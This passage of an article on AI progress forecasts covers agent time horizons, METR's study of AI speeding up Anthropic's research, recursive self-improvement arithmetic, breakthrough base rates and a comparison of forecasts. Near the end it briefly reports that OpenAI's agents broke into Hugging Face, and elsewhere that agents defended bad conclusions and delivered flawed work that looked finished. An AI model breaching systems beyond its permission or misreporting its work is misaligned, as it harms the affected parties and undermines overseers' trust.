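Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, thinks the starting point is wrong. OpenAI published figures in September 2026 on its own researchers' use of agents. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates from these figures that the agents' 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and that July was no better than the average. Extrapolating from Epoch's index would have given GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of about four hours, 16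 times as long.

In November he repeated the exercise with newer data. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google. The OpenAI figure already accounts for broken tools and for researchers who gave agents vague or impossible tasks.

Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Naam points out that the gap he found at OpenAI is 33-fold, so even a tenfold correction would leave the benchmark about three times too optimistic.

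OpenAI's own November figures appear to show much faster improvement. OpenAI reported that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours. The October agents therefore did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long. The length of task that agents could complete 23% of the time more than doubled in seven months.

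Both readings can be right because agents have become much more likely to finish a hard task but still fail too many easy ones. Someone who gives an agent a day's work and checks the result will notice the improvement on hard tasks, but to stop checking, they would need agents to fail less often on easy ones. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate.

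The average also covers kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software to run models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that seemingly finished work sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

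If the starting horizon is 16 minutes instead of 3.1 hours, an agent needs 9.3 doublings to reach a working month. That would take 37 months at the faster rate and 65 at the slower one. Both estimates may be too short, since Naam finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

All these dates would come sooner if AI systems made AI research faster. The best evidence that they do comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If a four-month doubling time shortened by that factor, an agent would reach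 tasks a working month long in about a year instead of 23 months.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change, and it guesses that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

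The shape of the curve is also debatable. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by growth about 1.6 times as fast as before. A single jump would be weak evidence that another will follow.

Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If progress has only doubled, either they are overestimating the benefit or something else, such as limited computing power, is holding the research back. They also had little time with the newest models, one of which finished training only in September or October. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to tell how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown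 Calls* (2026).

Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's report as a sign that AI could fully automate its own development in less than a year if the trend continues. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. Naam thinks the feedback is too weak for that, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

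A simple sum shows what a weak loop would do. Suppose each improvement in AI helps researchers make a further improvement r times as large. The total is

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

If r is 0.2, the total is 1.25, so the loop adds a quarter to what people would have achieved without it. The process sustains itself only when r reaches 1. Its speed then also depends on how long each round takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes this factor as neglected. If building and testing a successor takes three months, the loop can run only four times a year.

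According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each step costs more than the last. Higher spending may therefore account for much of the acceleration, and spending can't keep multiplying forever. Dwarkesh Patel, however, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to research results in 2026 through persistence and a wide range of techniques. The comparison holds best for the parts of AI research that have quick, clear tests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were very persistent, but much of that persistence went into defending a bad conclusion.

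Commercial growth is weaker evidence than it looks. In early 2026, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was now growing at an annualized rate of 8-fold. But OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the combined rate would rise as Anthropic's share of revenue grew, even if neither company sped up.

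A shortage of training data could slow progress. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI systems will probably need new methods that learn more from each example to do work that no program can check. If so, progress would slow first in the work that most needs a supervisor, while benchmark scores in maths and coding kept rising.

### Predicting a discovery

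If a new method is necessary, the obvious way to estimate when it will arrive is from how often new methods have appeared in the past. The usual examples are deep learning in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024.

Yann LeCun and his colleagues were training neural networks to read handwritten digits by 1989, but most of the field took up the approach only after AlexNet's success in 2012. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public in November 2022. Chain-of-thought prompting appeared in 2022, OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, and most leading developers released rival models during 2025. By this count, the time from idea to wide use fell from over 20 years to five and then to about three.

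The pattern depends on which starting dates are chosen. The wait is eight years if it is counted from the introduction of attention, the transformer's central mechanism, in 2014. For reasoning models, it is seven years if counted from the reinforcement learning method PPO, which dates from 2017. Nobody knows which of today's obscure papers will later be treated as starting points.

Three cases are also too few to show reliably how often breakthroughs happen. If they arrive at random, at a constant average rate, three in the 14 years from 2012 to 2026 would suggest one about every five years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from one every 1.6 years to one every 23 years. The chance of at least one in the next five years could then be anywhere from 20% to 96%. Even this range overstates the method's reliability, because the count starts in a year chosen for its breakthrough. The next breakthrough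 might also improve something other than reasoning, such as memory.

A useful discovery could spread quickly. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* attributes ChatGPT's rapid growth to the graphics-chip factories, huge amounts of digital text, and computer-based office work that already existed in 2022. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about a thousandfold since then. A method that ran on existing chips could reach millions of users within months, but one that needed new hardware or a new kind of data would take longer.

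AI systems may also help make the discovery. OpenAI's researchers credited people with all the central ideas they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. But according to Infobae, one person who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had identified key insights. Another said he had the main idea himself, but that it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, and a helpful suggestion is far from a new way for machines to reason, but OpenAI's staff hadn't reported this kind of contribution two months earlier.

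### What are forecasters predicting?

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the middle of the century, partly because they describe different things. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when one system will pass specified sets of tests. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records) for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026).

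| Forecast | What would have to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 scenario (2025) | AI that completes software tasks that take a person over a year | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI | A researcher that sets its own questions, under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | One system that passes tests of conversation, language, maths and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | One system that passes harder tests and can also assemble a model car | October 2032 |
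| Superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| Expert panel | The same | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates show how much a definition can matter. Similar numbers of people answered both questions, but their July 2026 forecasts were four years apart. The expert panel's definition is even harder to meet because it includes the word "every". If AI outperformed excellent accountants in 2029 and excellent psychotherapists in 2050, the definition would not be met until 2050.

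The panel's date is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median panel member gave that an 80% chance. If half of that 80% falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by then is about 40%.

The forecasts differ partly because of their definitions, but also because the AI Futures Project expects AI research to speed itself up a great deal and many of the panel's experts don't. None of the forecasts in the table is for when an ordinary office agent will be able to work alone. OpenAI says it expects its automated researcher to work under human supervision. An unattended bookkeeping agent wouldn't need to come up with original research questions or have a psychotherapist's skills.

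AI 2027 also relies less on extrapolation than its charts suggest. It had to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that outperforms the best coders to AI that outperforms the best AI researchers. According to Lunt's *My AI Predictions for 2027*, it gave a 30% chance that this step would be a scientific problem rather than an engineering one, in which case it would take about five years without AI's help. Lunt, a programmer, asks why five years and not one month or a thousand years. His objection applies equally to anyone who says that a reasoning breakthrough is ten years off.

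### How have earlier forecasts done?

The Information reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected the company to reach its first target, AI with the research ability of an intern, by September 2026. That month OpenAI said it had reached the goal, which it defined as work done "under human direction", including tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were finishing only 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks unaided in October, so the claim depends heavily on that human direction.

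Events look ahead of, close to or far behind the AI 2027 scenario depending on the measure. The scenario predicted an 80% horizon of about 11 hours by July 2026. Extrapolating from Epoch's index gives GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about 11 hours, two months later than predicted. Naam's figure for real work inside OpenAI that July was 44 times shorter than the scenario's. Mowshowitz, judging by how much AI is speeding up research, thinks events are several months ahead of the scenario.

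Experts have tended to underestimate AI progress on benchmarks. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff also hadn't expected much acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

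The sceptics' record is more mixed. In *A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, Thane Ruthenis predicted that reinforcement learning would make LLMs reliable at particular kinds of task, but that this ability wouldn't carry over to work that can't be easily checked. He had expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that would let them reason indefinitely. Instead, he thought, each generation used much more computing power to reason only slightly further, and a real breakthrough might not come until the 2030s.

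The first prediction has held up fairly well, judging by the models' failures at METR's test-design task and at Kirgis and colleagues' research questions. But "slightly longer" was wrong, because the best 50% horizon rose from about an hour when he wrote to at least 16 hours little more than a year later. It is harder to say whether the cost rose as steeply as he expected, though Garicano and Imas's findings suggest it did.

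Later in 2025, Lunt predicted that by the end of 2027 people would broadly acknowledge that LLMs had plateaued and be discussing what should replace them. He expected a plateau because LLMs pass text through a fixed number of layers for each token, 96 in GPT-3, which he thinks leaves too little room to explore and abandon ideas. He considers chains of thought a "hack" that only partly makes up for this.

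Lunt's forecast has a year left to run. Critics are certainly discussing replacements, but neither Epoch's index nor OpenAI's shows a plateau. Lunt also predicted that AI would make no important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem is evidence against that, unless a lucky combination of ideas counts as an accident. He also predicted that nothing particularly scary would happen, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

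He was right that agents would stay on task much longer without supervision, especially when the task was simple and well specified. He also predicted that AI would be able to beat a wide variety of unfamiliar video games by the end of 2027, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that he may have been too cautious. His prediction that AI research would still need people has held so far, since Anthropic's index rated none of the company's research free of human involvement.
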